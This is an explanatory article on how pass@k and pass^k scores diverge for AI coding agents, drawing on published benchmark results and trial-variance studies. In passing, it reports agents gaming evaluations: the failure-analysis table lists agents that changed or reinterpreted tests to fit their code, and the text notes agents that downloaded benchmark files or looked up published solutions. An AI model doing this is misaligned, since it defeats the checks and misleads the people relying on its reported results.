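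Two trials per task would not reveal any of this. On a large benchmark with tasks in the same proportions, both agents should pass both trials on 37.5% of tasks, neither on 37.5%, and exactly one on 25%. Singh and Singh (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. Let p be an agent's chance of passing a given task on one trial. A tester who knows only how many tasks had each number of passes out of n trials can determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n, and nothing beyond them. More tasks make the estimates of these averages more precise, but estimating the averages of higher powers requires more trials per task.

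### What happens as k grows

Agent A scores 60% on everything, whatever the value of k. Agent B's two scores move steadily apart:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 65% | 87.8% | 95.7% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| pass^k | 65% | 42.3% | 27.5% | 11.6% | 1.3% |

As k grows, the chance of failing k times in a row shrinks towards zero on any task where p is above 0, so pass@k approaches the share of tasks with p above 0. The chance of passing k times in a row shrinks towards zero on any task where p is below 1, so pass^k approaches the share of tasks with p equal to 1. Both limits are 60% for agent A. For agent B, pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k approaches 0%.

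At large k, both scores lose most of the information that distinguishes one agent from another. As k grows, a task with a 1% chance of passing on each attempt and a task with a 99% chance both approach a score of 1 under pass@k and 0 under pass^k. The change can be slow, since a task with a 1% chance needs 299 attempts before the chance of at least one pass reaches 95%.

Dragoi and colleagues warn that a high pass@k at large k may reflect lucky guesses. On one set of probability questions with only 30 possible answers, a model reached a pass@k of 100% when it had 8,192 attempts per question. Guessing a working program is much harder than guessing one of 30 numbers, but pass@k at large k still counts a lucky guess the same as a solution.

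Changing k can also reverse the order of two agents on the *same* score. The agent with a 27% chance of solving each task is far behind agent A on pass@1 and still behind on pass@2 (46.7% versus 60%), but it is ahead on pass@3. A claim that one agent has the better pass@k is therefore incomplete without the value of k.

A finite set of trials can't establish either limit because, as Milletarì and Kundu note, failing or passing every trial doesn't prove that p is 0 or 1.

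Singh and Singh examined what 16 trials per problem could establish about the failure rate at k = 1,000, even with an unlimited number of similar problems. They used public records of 10,000 answers per problem from Llama 3 models in four cases, three with mathematics questions and one with programming contest problems. The highest failure rate consistent with the 16-trial results was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the case. Of the 140 programming problems, 87 had no correct answer in 10,000 attempts, but even that doesn't show that the model could never solve them.

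### Working out the range of a missing pass@3

Some benchmarks run three trials per task and publish pass@1 and pass^3 but not pass@3. Readers can calculate a range for pass@3 from the two published scores.

With three trials, every task has 0, 1, 2 or 3 passes. Pass^3 is the share of tasks with three. Subtracting it from pass@1 leaves the passes that came from mixed tasks, and multiplying by 3 turns this into the number of such passes per task on the benchmark. What the published scores don't show is how many tasks those passes were spread over. If every mixed task had two passes, there were as few mixed tasks as possible. If every mixed task had only one, there were as many as possible. Pass@3 counts the mixed tasks as well as those with three passes, so:

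- the lowest possible pass@3 is pass^3 + 1.5 × (pass@1 − pass^3)
- the highest possible pass@3 is pass^3 + 3 × (pass@1 − pass^3), or 100% if that is smaller

The five invented tasks from the first section had a pass@1 of 60% and a pass^3 of 40%. Those two scores imply a pass@3 between 70% and 100%, and the actual value was 80%.

Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) published results of this kind in *SWE Atlas*. Their benchmark has 284 tasks in which coding agents answer questions about a codebase, write tests or reorganise code without changing what it does. The table shows the results of applying the formulas to three models that they ran in mini-SWE-agent, a harness whose only tool is a command line.

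| Model | pass@1 | pass^3 | Possible pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 38.9% | 27.1% | 45% to 63% |
| GPT 5.4 | 38.0% | 28.9% | 43% to 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.1% | 9.9% | 24% to 37% |

Opus 4.7 scores higher than GPT 5.4 on pass@1 and lower on pass^3, though the pass@1 difference is much smaller than the margin of error of about 3 points on each score. The two models' ranges of possible pass@3 scores overlap, so the published scores don't show which was ahead on that measure. Kimi K2.5 must have been behind both on pass@3, because its highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of either.

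These ranges describe what happened in the three recorded trials, assuming both published scores cover the same trials of the same tasks. They don't include uncertainty about how the models would do in three new trials.

### When the rankings have to agree

If one agent's p is at least as high as another's on every task, each of its scores is at least as high for any k, because all three functions rise with p.

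A weaker condition is also sufficient. Dragoi and colleagues prove that if one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k is at least as high for every k. The proof only requires positive weights, so it also works for pass^k. One can check this condition by sorting each agent's values of p from highest to lowest and comparing the two lists position by position.

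For example, suppose one agent's chances of solving three tasks are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and another's are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The second agent is better on the second task. But when each agent's chances are sorted from highest to lowest, the second agent's are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, which are lower than the first agent's at every position, so the first agent leads on every score at every k.

If neither agent's sorted list is at least as high as the other's at every position, the two scores may or may not rank the agents the same way at small k. At large enough k, the agent with the higher value at the first difference from the top has the higher pass^k, and the agent with the higher value at the first difference from the bottom has the higher pass@k. Agent A's list runs from 1 down to 0, while B's has 0.65 at both ends, so A has the higher pass^k and B has the higher pass@k. Agent C is higher than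 D at both ends, so it leads on both scores.

The position-by-position comparison also works on recorded results if both agents ran the same number of tasks, with the same number of trials per task. A tester can sort each agent's pass counts instead of the unknown values of p. If one agent's count is at least as high as the other's at every position, its estimated pass@1, pass@k and pass^k will be at least as high for every k up to the number of trials per task.

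## How far apart are the scores in measured coding agents?

Bjarnason and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran 60,000 trials to measure how much a coding agent's results vary when its settings stay the same. They tested three models with downloadable weights on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general-purpose model, and DeepSWE-preview is a version of it trained further on coding tasks. Mistral's Devstral-2 is a larger model built for coding agents.

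Each model ran in two harnesses. The researchers wrote one, nano-agent, so that no model could have been trained on it. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview was trained with it. Each pairing ran at the temperature the model's developers recommend and at zero (temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is). That makes 12 configurations, each with ten trials per task.

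The paper gives all three scores for two configurations, both at the recommended temperature:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

Pass@5 is higher than pass^5 by 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview and 27.1 points for Devstral-2. In five trials per task, DeepSWE-preview would on average pass 15.5% of the tasks every time, fail 47.1% every time and get mixed results on the other 37.4%. Both agents passed about half of their trials on the mixed tasks.

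The gaps between the two scores are large, but they would be much larger if the tasks were equally difficult. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, its pass@5 would be 87.9% and its pass^5 would be 0.5%.

The largest rise from pass@1 to pass@5 is 24.9 points, according to the paper's results section. Devstral-2 had this rise in R2E-Gym at temperature 0, where its pass@1 was 35.4%, so its pass@5 must have been about 60.3%. The paper's introduction and conclusion incorrectly describe 24.9 points as the largest gap between the best and worst cases, although DeepSWE-preview's gap is 37.4 points.

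Devstral-2's consistency in nano-agent can't be a property of the model alone, because in R2E-Gym the same model had the largest rise of all 12 configurations. Bjarnason and colleagues take its narrower gaps in nano-agent as a sign that stronger models solve tasks more consistently, but the R2E-Gym result counts against that interpretation.

Little of this is visible in the overall scores, because good and bad luck on individual tasks mostly cancels out over 500 tasks. DeepSWE-preview's ten runs in R2E-Gym scored between 31.6% and 37.0%. Across the 12 configurations, the gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

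The published scores provide a check on this explanation. If each task's result were an independent draw, the pass@5 and pass^5 scores would imply a standard deviation between runs of 1.3 to 1.4 points for DeepSWE-preview and 1.1 to 1.2 for Devstral-2. The measured values were 1.5 and 1.1. Chance on individual tasks therefore accounts for nearly all of the variation between runs, and there is little sign that some runs do better or worse across the whole benchmark. A lead of two or three points in a single run can still easily be luck, and the researchers estimate that detecting a true 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent.

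### Why identical trials diverge

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. At temperatures above 0, the pick is random, with more likely tokens chosen more often. The probabilities depend on everything written so far, so once two trials differ by one token, their probabilities differ from there on.

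When DeepSWE-preview ran in nano-agent at temperature 1.0, two trials of the same task typically diverged almost immediately, with the first difference at a median position of token 5.

Trials still diverged at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token and should in theory make every trial identical. They diverged later, with the median first difference moving from token 5 to token 56 for DeepSWE-preview and from token 9 to token 32 for Qwen3-32B. The standard deviation between runs rose for four of the six pairings of model and harness and fell for none. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the rises may not be real. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's pass@1 in nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%, while Devstral-2's hardly changed.

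Some of the variation that remains at temperature 0 comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited digits and round after each operation, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding loses the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

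Rounding errors inside a language model are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one computer setup. On another, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so the two answers continued with different words.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 setups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together). One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation across the setups of about 9 points in a common 16-bit number format and zero in a 32-bit format, which keeps more digits. On easy programming problems, its standard deviation was 1.7 points with 16 bits and 0.4 with 32. The models wrote each answer in one go, without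 tools, so these figures don't directly apply to coding agents.

This can happen even on the same hardware. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the order of additions depends on how a GPU schedules its parallel work. Thinking Machines Lab disputes that, because repeating the same calculation on the same batch gives exactly the same result. It attributes the variation to changes in batch size. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time, and the software divides up its sums differently for large and small groups, so one user's answer can depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

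Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen3 model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab changed the software to add numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the best version of the changed software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. The change also works only within one type of GPU, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out, so a tester with different hardware could still get different text.

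Even if a model produced identical text in every trial, the results could differ because an agent's commands run on a real machine. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an infrastructure error rate of 5.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when the system shut down any trial that exceeded its memory allowance, even briefly. Without a cap, the rate was 0.5%. Most of the tasks that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway, but a brief memory spike can also end a trial that would otherwise have passed.

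Variation in grading is another possible cause, which *Identical Runs, Different Results* checked. Its agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the score was the chance that the program would rank a late flight above a punctual one. Rerunning a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002. The typical standard deviation between identical runs of an agent was 0.0107, about fifty times as large and also larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst averages of the six pairings of agent and model. Nearly all the variation between runs therefore came from differences in the programs the agents wrote.

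### A split at token 94

Bjarnason and colleagues describe one pair of diverging trials in detail. The agent had to add a method to `Paginator`, a class in the web framework Django that divides long lists into pages, so that programmers could loop over the pages directly. Both trials used Qwen3-32B in nano-agent at temperature 0.

The two trials were identical for the first 93 tokens, in which the model restated the request and planned to find where the class was defined. At token 94, one trial continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first then looked inside a single file, `django/core/paginator.py`, while the second searched the whole `django/core/` directory.

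In both trials, the agent found the right file. In the trial with the narrow search, it put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and the trial failed. In the trial with the broad search, it looked at the code's structure more carefully and put the method in the right place, and the trial passed.

Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to the difference in wording, which is plausible, but two trials are too few to establish it. In the failing trial, the agent was already in the right file, and it might have placed the method correctly on another attempt even with the same narrow search. A better test would restart many trials from each version of token 94 and compare the pass rates.

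Most early differences between trials can't determine whether they pass. Trials of all three models typically diverged within the first 1% of their length, yet Devstral-2 in nano-agent passed almost half of the tasks in all five trials. Trials with different wording often end in equally good code. The researchers expect results to vary more on longer tasks, where an early difference has more time to grow, but they didn't test this.

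### Three trials on SWE Atlas

Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI models, completed SWE Atlas in May 2026. Raghavendra and colleagues ran each agent three times on the benchmark's 124 codebase questions, 90 test-writing tasks and 70 reorganisation tasks.

The grading is stricter than on SWE-bench. Besides any automatic tests, a language model checks each submission against a list of requirements written by experts, and a submission that misses one mandatory requirement fails. One task was to find out why an email service sometimes sent replies to the wrong user. GPT 5.4 started the application and reproduced the fault, but it failed because it never tried the case in which no contact matched the address. An agent that tries such a case in one trial but not in the next will have mixed results.

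The table shows seven of the paper's 14 configurations. Codex is the harness OpenAI supplies for its own models, and Claude Code is the one Anthropic supplies for its own. The margins are the paper's 95% confidence intervals, which it gives for pass@1 only.

| Model | Harness | pass@1 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | Codex | 43.49% ± 3.32 | 29.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 41.89% ± 3.31 | 29.2% |
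| Opus 4.7 | mini-SWE-agent | 38.94% ± 3.25 | 27.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | mini-SWE-agent | 38.00% ± 3.26 | 28.9% |
| Opus 4.6 | mini-SWE-agent | 31.83% ± 3.12 | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 31.63% ± 3.12 | 14.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 15.20% ± 2.41 | 6.0% |

In mini-SWE-agent, the change in ranking between Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4 from pass@1 to pass^3 means little. The pass@1 difference is well within the margin of error. The pass^3 difference is 82 of 284 tasks versus 77, and a score based on that many tasks has a margin of about 5 points in each direction. In the companies' own harnesses, GPT 5.4 leads on pass@1 instead, and the two tie on pass^3. These results give no good reason to prefer either model.

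The published margins are also somewhat too narrow for predicting how the agents would do on new tasks. They were calculated as if the 852 trials were independent, but three trials of the same task tend to have similar results. Allowing for this would widen the margin on Opus 4.7's score from 3.25 points to about 5.

Opus 4.6 in mini-SWE-agent and Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code are a more informative pair. Their pass@1 scores are only 0.2 points apart, but Opus passed 60 tasks all three times and Sonnet only 41. More than half of Sonnet's passes came on tasks that it also failed at least once, compared with a third of Opus's. The difference in pass^3 is about twice its standard error, which is decent evidence, though weaker than it looks because this pair stands out from many possible pairs. The harness probably doesn't explain the difference. When Opus 4.6 ran in Claude Code, its pass^3 was 34%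 lower than its pass@1, about the same drop as in mini-SWE-agent, while Sonnet's drop was 54%.

Across all 14 configurations, pass^3 was 24% to 61% lower than pass@1. The paper also charts pass@3, without printing the values, and describes it as two to three times pass^3. Siegel (2026), in *SWE Atlas is Complete*, writes that models are "two to three times more likely to succeed on one attempt" than on all three. "One attempt" here has to mean at least one of three, because pass@1 is about 1.3 to 2.5 times pass^3.

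Even for pass@3, the range is only approximate. The formulas at the end of the previous section imply that GPT 5.4's pass@3 in mini-SWE-agent is at most 1.94 times its pass^3, while MiniMax M2.5's is at least 3.3 times its pass^3.

Some of the mixed results could come from inconsistent grading by the judging model. Raghavendra and colleagues had it grade the same 30 answers five times, and it gave the same verdict every time on all but about four of the 510 individual requirements (99.2%). Even if those four were in different answers, they could have changed the overall result for at most four of the 30, and only where the answer met every other requirement. Inconsistent grading therefore probably explains only a few of the mixed tasks.

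Repeated trials also reveal failures that aren't random. One task was to add a method to k6, a tool for testing how websites handle heavy traffic. The method had to return a stored result when called a second time with the same input. Sonnet 4.6 wrote a version that ran the code again on every call, and it failed the same hidden test in all three trials.

Newer models have since overtaken all of these. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was first on the leaderboard that Raghavendra and colleagues started for the test-writing tasks, with 67.0%. GPT-6 Astra was fifth with 50.7%, GPT 5.4 was eighth with 44.4%, and Opus 4.7 was fourteenth with 38.5%. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Scale changed the dataset in July after finding that newer models were looking up the published solutions. The leaderboard ranks models by pass@1 and doesn't list pass^3, so it doesn't show whether the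 newer models are also more consistent.

### Newer agents

Other benchmarks report repeated trials of more recent models. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a set of game-programming tasks, reports identical pass@1 scores for two agents. It calls the all-trials-pass score "worst@3".

| Model | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 45.37% | 62.50% | 27.78% |
| GLM-5.2 | 34.72% | 48.61% | 22.22% |
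| Kimi-K3 | 34.72% | 51.39% | 15.28% |

The percentages correspond to 72 tasks with three trials each, so GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 each passed 75 of 216 trials. Kimi-K3 passed 37 tasks at least once and GLM-5.2 passed 35, but GLM-5.2 passed 16 tasks all three times and Kimi-K3 only 11. A developer who can check several attempts might prefer Kimi-K3, while one who accepts the first result has no reason to prefer either. But the differences are only two tasks on pass@3 and five on pass^3, so three new trials per task could easily reverse them.

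In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), two of the strongest recent models rank in opposite order on pass@1 and pass@4. Each of the 69 tasks has several steps in which the agent builds on its own earlier code, and a trial passes only if every step earns full credit. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 17.8% on pass@1 and 24.6% on pass@4, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 10.1% on pass@1 and 27.5% on pass@4.

Fable 5.1 passed 49 of its 276 trials, spread over 17 tasks, and Gemini 4 Argon passed 28, spread over 19 tasks. Fable 5.1 passed an average of almost three of the four trials on each task it solved at least once, and Gemini 4 Argon about one and a half. Gemini 4 Argon's two-task lead on pass@4 is too small to show that it can solve more tasks. Its pass^4 is at most 4.3%, because with 28 passes over 19 tasks it can have passed all four trials on at most three tasks.

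Even larger gaps can occur when the overall score is stable. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 test scenarios. The model's overall quality score, out of 100, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 between runs. But it passed the final check in all five runs on 15 scenarios, in only some runs on 16, and in none on one, giving a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 47%. *AgentLens* chose a mid-range model to expose this kind of variation, so the 50-point gap isn't typical of agents in general.

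GLM-5.1 and its successor, GLM-5.2, also appear in *SWE-Together* (2026), which ran seven models twice on 109 tasks modelled on interactive sessions with a user. Pass@1 rose from 52% for GLM-5.1 to 55% for GLM-5.2, and pass^2 rose from 35% to 42%. With two runs per task, pass@2 equals 2 × pass@1 − pass^2, which gives about 69% for GLM-5.1 and 68% for GLM-5.2. The two models solved about the same number of tasks at least once, but GLM-5.2 solved more tasks both times.

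## Which changes to a model or harness move one score and not the other?

Replacing GLM-5.1 with GLM-5.2 on *SWE-Together* raised pass^2 but not pass@2, and some other changes do the opposite. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, the finite element study, provides the most detailed evidence. It ran the same 17 tasks with and without tools and published the number of passes on each task.

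Each task asks for a Python function that does one engineering calculation, such as how a thin plate bends under a load. The grader runs the function on a set of inputs and compares the results with those of a reference program. Every model had five trials per task, so its scores on a task depend only on how many of the five it passed:

| Passes in five trials | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
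| pass@1 | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| pass@3 | 0% | 60% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| pass^3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 40% | 100% |

The first pass on a task adds 60 points to its pass@3 and nothing to its pass^3, and the fifth pass does the reverse. A change to a model or harness therefore mostly moves pass@3 if it produces first successes on a few tasks, and pass^3 if it removes the last failures. With only 17 tasks, a first or fifth pass on one task raises the corresponding overall score by 3.5 points.

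### Fifteen models without tools

The study first tested 15 models without a harness. Each model wrote the function in a single reply and couldn't run it, so these results describe models, not coding agents. The table shows the six models with the highest pass@1 and two lower-ranked models.

| Model, without tools | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 93.5% | 79.4% |
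| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 95.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 93.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 80.0% | 87.6% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78.8% | 87.6% | 68.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% | 62.9% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.8% | 73.5% | 36.5% |

Gemini 4 Argon has the highest pass@3 and Claude Fable 5.1 the highest pass^3. Argon was the only model to pass all 17 tasks at least once. Fable never passed the hardest of three plate-bending tasks, but it passed 13 tasks on all five trials, compared with Argon's 12. Argon's lead on pass@3 depends on its single pass on that plate-bending task, without which Fable would be ahead. At least three results would have to change to erase Fable's lead on pass^3.

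Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each passed 67 of 85 trials, but Opus passed more tasks at least once (16 versus 15), while Flash passed more tasks every time (11 versus 10). One different result could reverse the order on either score, so this pair shows how two models can swap ranks but is no reason to choose one over the other.

Argon and GPT-6 Astra are also level on pass@1, with 70 passes each. But Argon leads by 2.4 points on both pass@3 and pass^3, so the gap between those two scores is 24.7 points for both models. The invented agents C and D showed the same pattern. Argon had more tasks that it always passed. On tasks with mixed results, Argon mostly failed and Astra mostly passed. Astra also failed every trial of one of the 17 tasks. Astra leads by 84.7% to 80.0% on the chance that at least two of three trials pass, which offsets Argon's leads on the other two scores. One changed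 result would be enough to reverse either of Argon's leads.

Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Pro are a better example. Gemma passed 45 trials and DeepSeek 44, yet DeepSeek leads by 10.6 points on pass@3 and Gemma leads by the same margin on pass^3. Gemma passed eight tasks in every trial and four others in only some trials, while DeepSeek passed six in every trial and nine others in only some. Each lead would remain if any two results changed.

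Of all 15 models, Gemma also had the pass^3 closest to its pass@1. Raghavendra and colleagues would treat this as a sign of high consistency, although Gemma failed nearly half of its trials.

### Adding tools and a chance to revise

Six of the models then attempted the same tasks as coding agents, in two harnesses. The researchers wrote the simpler one, SimpleAgent, which lets a model run Python code and submit an answer. OpenHands is a general-purpose harness with file editing, a command line and web browsing. Both harnesses limited each trial to two million tokens, 200 steps and two hours. Each cell below gives pass@3, then pass^3.

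| Model | No tools | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.6% / 65.9% | 96.5% / 77.1% | 91.2% / 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.1% / 52.4% | 85.3% / 64.1% | 88.2% / 72.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.8% / 42.9% | 85.3% / 57.1% | 72.9% / 30.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.6% / 38.8% | 80.6% / 38.2% | 76.5% / 37.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.4% / 14.1% | 80.0% / 53.5% | 67.6% / 27.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.2% / 42.9% | 78.2% / 41.2% | 71.2% / 42.9% |

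SimpleAgent raised GPT-5.6 Luna's pass@3 by 10 points and left its pass^3 at about 38%. Luna went from no passes to one on two tasks, and from one pass to two on two more. These four changes raised pass@3 without affecting pass^3. Luna also went from four passes to five on one task and fell from five to four on another, which cancelled out in pass^3. Luna's total rose only from 46 passes to 49.

SimpleAgent had nearly the opposite effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, raising its pass^3 by 11.7 points and its pass@3 by only 1.2. Sol didn't pass any task that it had always failed before, but on a task about solid blocks under load, for example, it went from passing three trials to passing all five. Because the effect differed this much between two models from the same company, a claim that SimpleAgent improves capability or reliability should name the model.

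With SimpleAgent, Luna ranks fourth of six models on pass@3 and last on pass^3. DeepSeek V4 Flash is just behind Luna on pass@3 but 15 points ahead on pass^3. SimpleAgent's tools helped DeepSeek V4 Flash far more than any other model. The number of tasks it passed in all three trials rose from one without the tools to nine with them. It also passed five tasks that it had failed in every trial without them, so both of its scores rose by 30 points or more.

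Claude Opus 5 has a higher pass@3 with SimpleAgent and a higher pass^3 with OpenHands. The pass@3 difference comes mostly from one task, which asks for the formulas that describe a triangular piece of a bending plate. Opus passed it twice with SimpleAgent and never with OpenHands. The pass^3 difference is very small, because Opus passed 13 tasks in every trial with each harness. OpenHands is ahead only because Opus's best result on the remaining tasks was four passes with OpenHands and three with SimpleAgent. The OpenHands trials also cost $74.15 in total, compared with $38.54 for SimpleAgent, so these results favour SimpleAgent for Opus.

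A harness can also lower both scores at once. Kimi K3 passed one task on all five trials without tools, but in OpenHands it ran out of tokens on all five and submitted nothing. That one task lowered both its pass@3 and its pass^3 by 5.9 points. Token or time limits stopped 83 of the 510 OpenHands trials, compared with nine of the 510 SimpleAgent trials. These limits therefore explain part of OpenHands' low scores, and raising them might change the comparison. They don't explain why Luna also went from five passes to none on a task in OpenHands, because it finished and submitted every time.

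Across the six models, SimpleAgent produced passes on 10 of the 102 model-task pairs that had none before, increased the number of passes on another 31, and reduced it on 12. Most of the improvement thus came on tasks the models could already sometimes do. Even so, none of the six reached the 79.4% pass^3 that Claude Fable 5.1 scored without any tools.

The study can't show which feature of a harness caused these effects, because SimpleAgent and OpenHands have different prompts, tools and submission rules, and only OpenHands had internet access. Some OpenHands agents downloaded files from the public repository of an earlier version of the benchmark. The 17 tasks cover only 11 distinct problems, because several are variants of the same problem with more or less helper code supplied. The study gives no confidence intervals, but if the 17 tasks are treated as a random sample of similar ones,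 the 95% margin on Opus 5's pass^3 in SimpleAgent is at least 20 points in each direction. The per-task counts are therefore weak evidence about which agent is best, though they are good evidence of how the scores diverge.

### Why agents submit wrong code after testing it

Both harnesses let an agent test its function before submitting it, and many of the failed submissions had passed the agent's own tests. The researchers examined all 249 trials in which an agent submitted a function that the grader rejected. Three language models read the record of each trial and assigned it to one or more categories of faulty checking. A fourth model decided the 145 cases in which the first three disagreed.

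| Fault in the agent's checks | Share of the 249 failures |
|---|---|
| Tests left out relevant cases | 73.1% |
| Tests checked only general properties | 70.3% |
| Tests shared an error or unchecked assumption with the code | 28.5% |
| Agent changed or reinterpreted a test to fit the code | 12.0% |
| Agent changed the code after testing and didn't retest | 6.0% |
| Tests were too lenient to catch real errors | 4.4% |

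GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tested a program for simulating vibrating solids only on a perfect cube, and the program failed the grader's test on a distorted shape. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a test that allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so a program that always returned zero would have passed.

Errors that the code and its tests share seem especially relevant to pass^3. In a task about how metal hardens as it deforms, Kimi K3 misread one of the material's parameters and then used the same misreading to calculate its tests' expected answers. Kimi passed this task on four of five trials in SimpleAgent and two of five in OpenHands, so it evidently avoided fatal mistakes in some trials. When it did misread the parameter, more tests of the same kind wouldn't have caught the error, but a second reader of the task description might have.

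The analysis covers only failures. Successful trials may have had equally narrow tests but happened to contain correct code, so the percentages don't show how much either score would rise with better checking.

### A separate tester

The researchers then tried a modified version of SimpleAgent in which one model, the coder, writes the function and a second, the tester, writes tests from the same task description. The tester can run the coder's function but can't read its source code. It keeps its tests from one version of the function to the next, sends the coder written feedback, and decides when to submit.

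| Setup | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra alone, no tools | 82.4% | 93.5% | 68.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 alone, no tools | 87.1% | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| Astra codes, Fable tests | 92.9% | 97.6% | 88.8% |
| Fable codes, Astra tests | 88.2% | 91.8% | 84.7% |

Both scores were the highest in the study when Astra wrote the code and Fable tested it, and the pair passed 15 of the 17 tasks every time. When Fable wrote the code and Astra tested it, Fable's pass^3 was 5.3 points higher than when it worked alone, but its pass@3 was 1.7 points lower. Fable passed every trial on two tasks that it had usually passed alone, but went from two passes to one on a task that it usually failed.

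In one trial, Astra, the tester, helped Fable correct a program for a rubber-like material. Fable's first version matched a known solution almost perfectly, but when Astra tried other loads and shapes, seven of its 15 tests failed. Fable's first correction reduced the failures to four. Astra then tested moving the object's whole boundary by the same amount, which exposed a wrong derivative. The third version passed all 27 tests Astra had written by then, and the grader accepted it.

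It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from having a separate tester. Neither Astra nor Fable ran alone in SimpleAgent, so the comparison also includes the benefit of running and revising code. A fair test would give one model the same tools and budget and ask it to check its own work.

The difference between the two pairings may also have little to do with testing. Most of it comes from the hardest plate-bending task, which the pair passed three times with Astra as coder and never with Fable. Astra had also passed that task three times without any tools, and Fable never had. The weaker pairing also had the better test-writer as its tester. In a separate part of the study, where models only wrote tests, 82.6% of Astra's tests accepted correct code and rejected faulty versions, compared with 49.9% of Fable's.

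### A stronger model

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a cheaper and a stronger model on the same 90 cases, with three trials per case. Each case is a recorded failure in a web service made of many small programs, and the agent has to name the part that caused it. The agents don't repair code, but in one harness, Codex, the model writes and runs its own analysis scripts. Another harness lets the model query the data in SQL, a database language.

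Replacing GPT-6 Luna with GPT-6.1 Sol (both newer than the Luna and Sol models in the finite element study) raised pass@3 by only 2 to 7 points, depending on the harness. The share of cases with mixed results fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. Since pass^3 is pass@3 minus the share of mixed cases, it must have risen by at least 26 points, from about 50% to roughly 80%.

The records of what the agents examined suggest that Sol, the stronger model, gained mostly by drawing the right conclusion more consistently from evidence that both models could find. Sol examined the faulty component only 2 to 5 percentage points more often than Luna, and it examined fewer components overall, but its first answer was right 14 to 18 points more often. Luna often examined the faulty component and then blamed something else.

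Bi and colleagues conclude that a stronger model mainly improves reliability, while a harness that lets the model investigate over several steps mainly improves aptitude, their term for pass@3. But the harness change also raised pass^3 for Luna. Moving from a single call over prepared evidence to Codex or the SQL harness raised Luna's pass@3 from 74% to about 85% and its pass^3 from about 44% to around 50%. Both scores rose because the share of mixed cases, which Luna solved in some trials but not all, hardly changed. The extra steps helped Luna solve cases it had always missed, some of them in every trial.

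This is one pair of models on one kind of task, so it doesn't establish a rule that stronger models gain mostly on pass^k.

### More reasoning effort

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before acting. Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, had agents build the same web application 90 times from one detailed specification. The application was a shared board where a team posts and moves cards. A human evaluator checked 14 features, and a trial counts as a pass below if all 14 worked without any corrective prompt.

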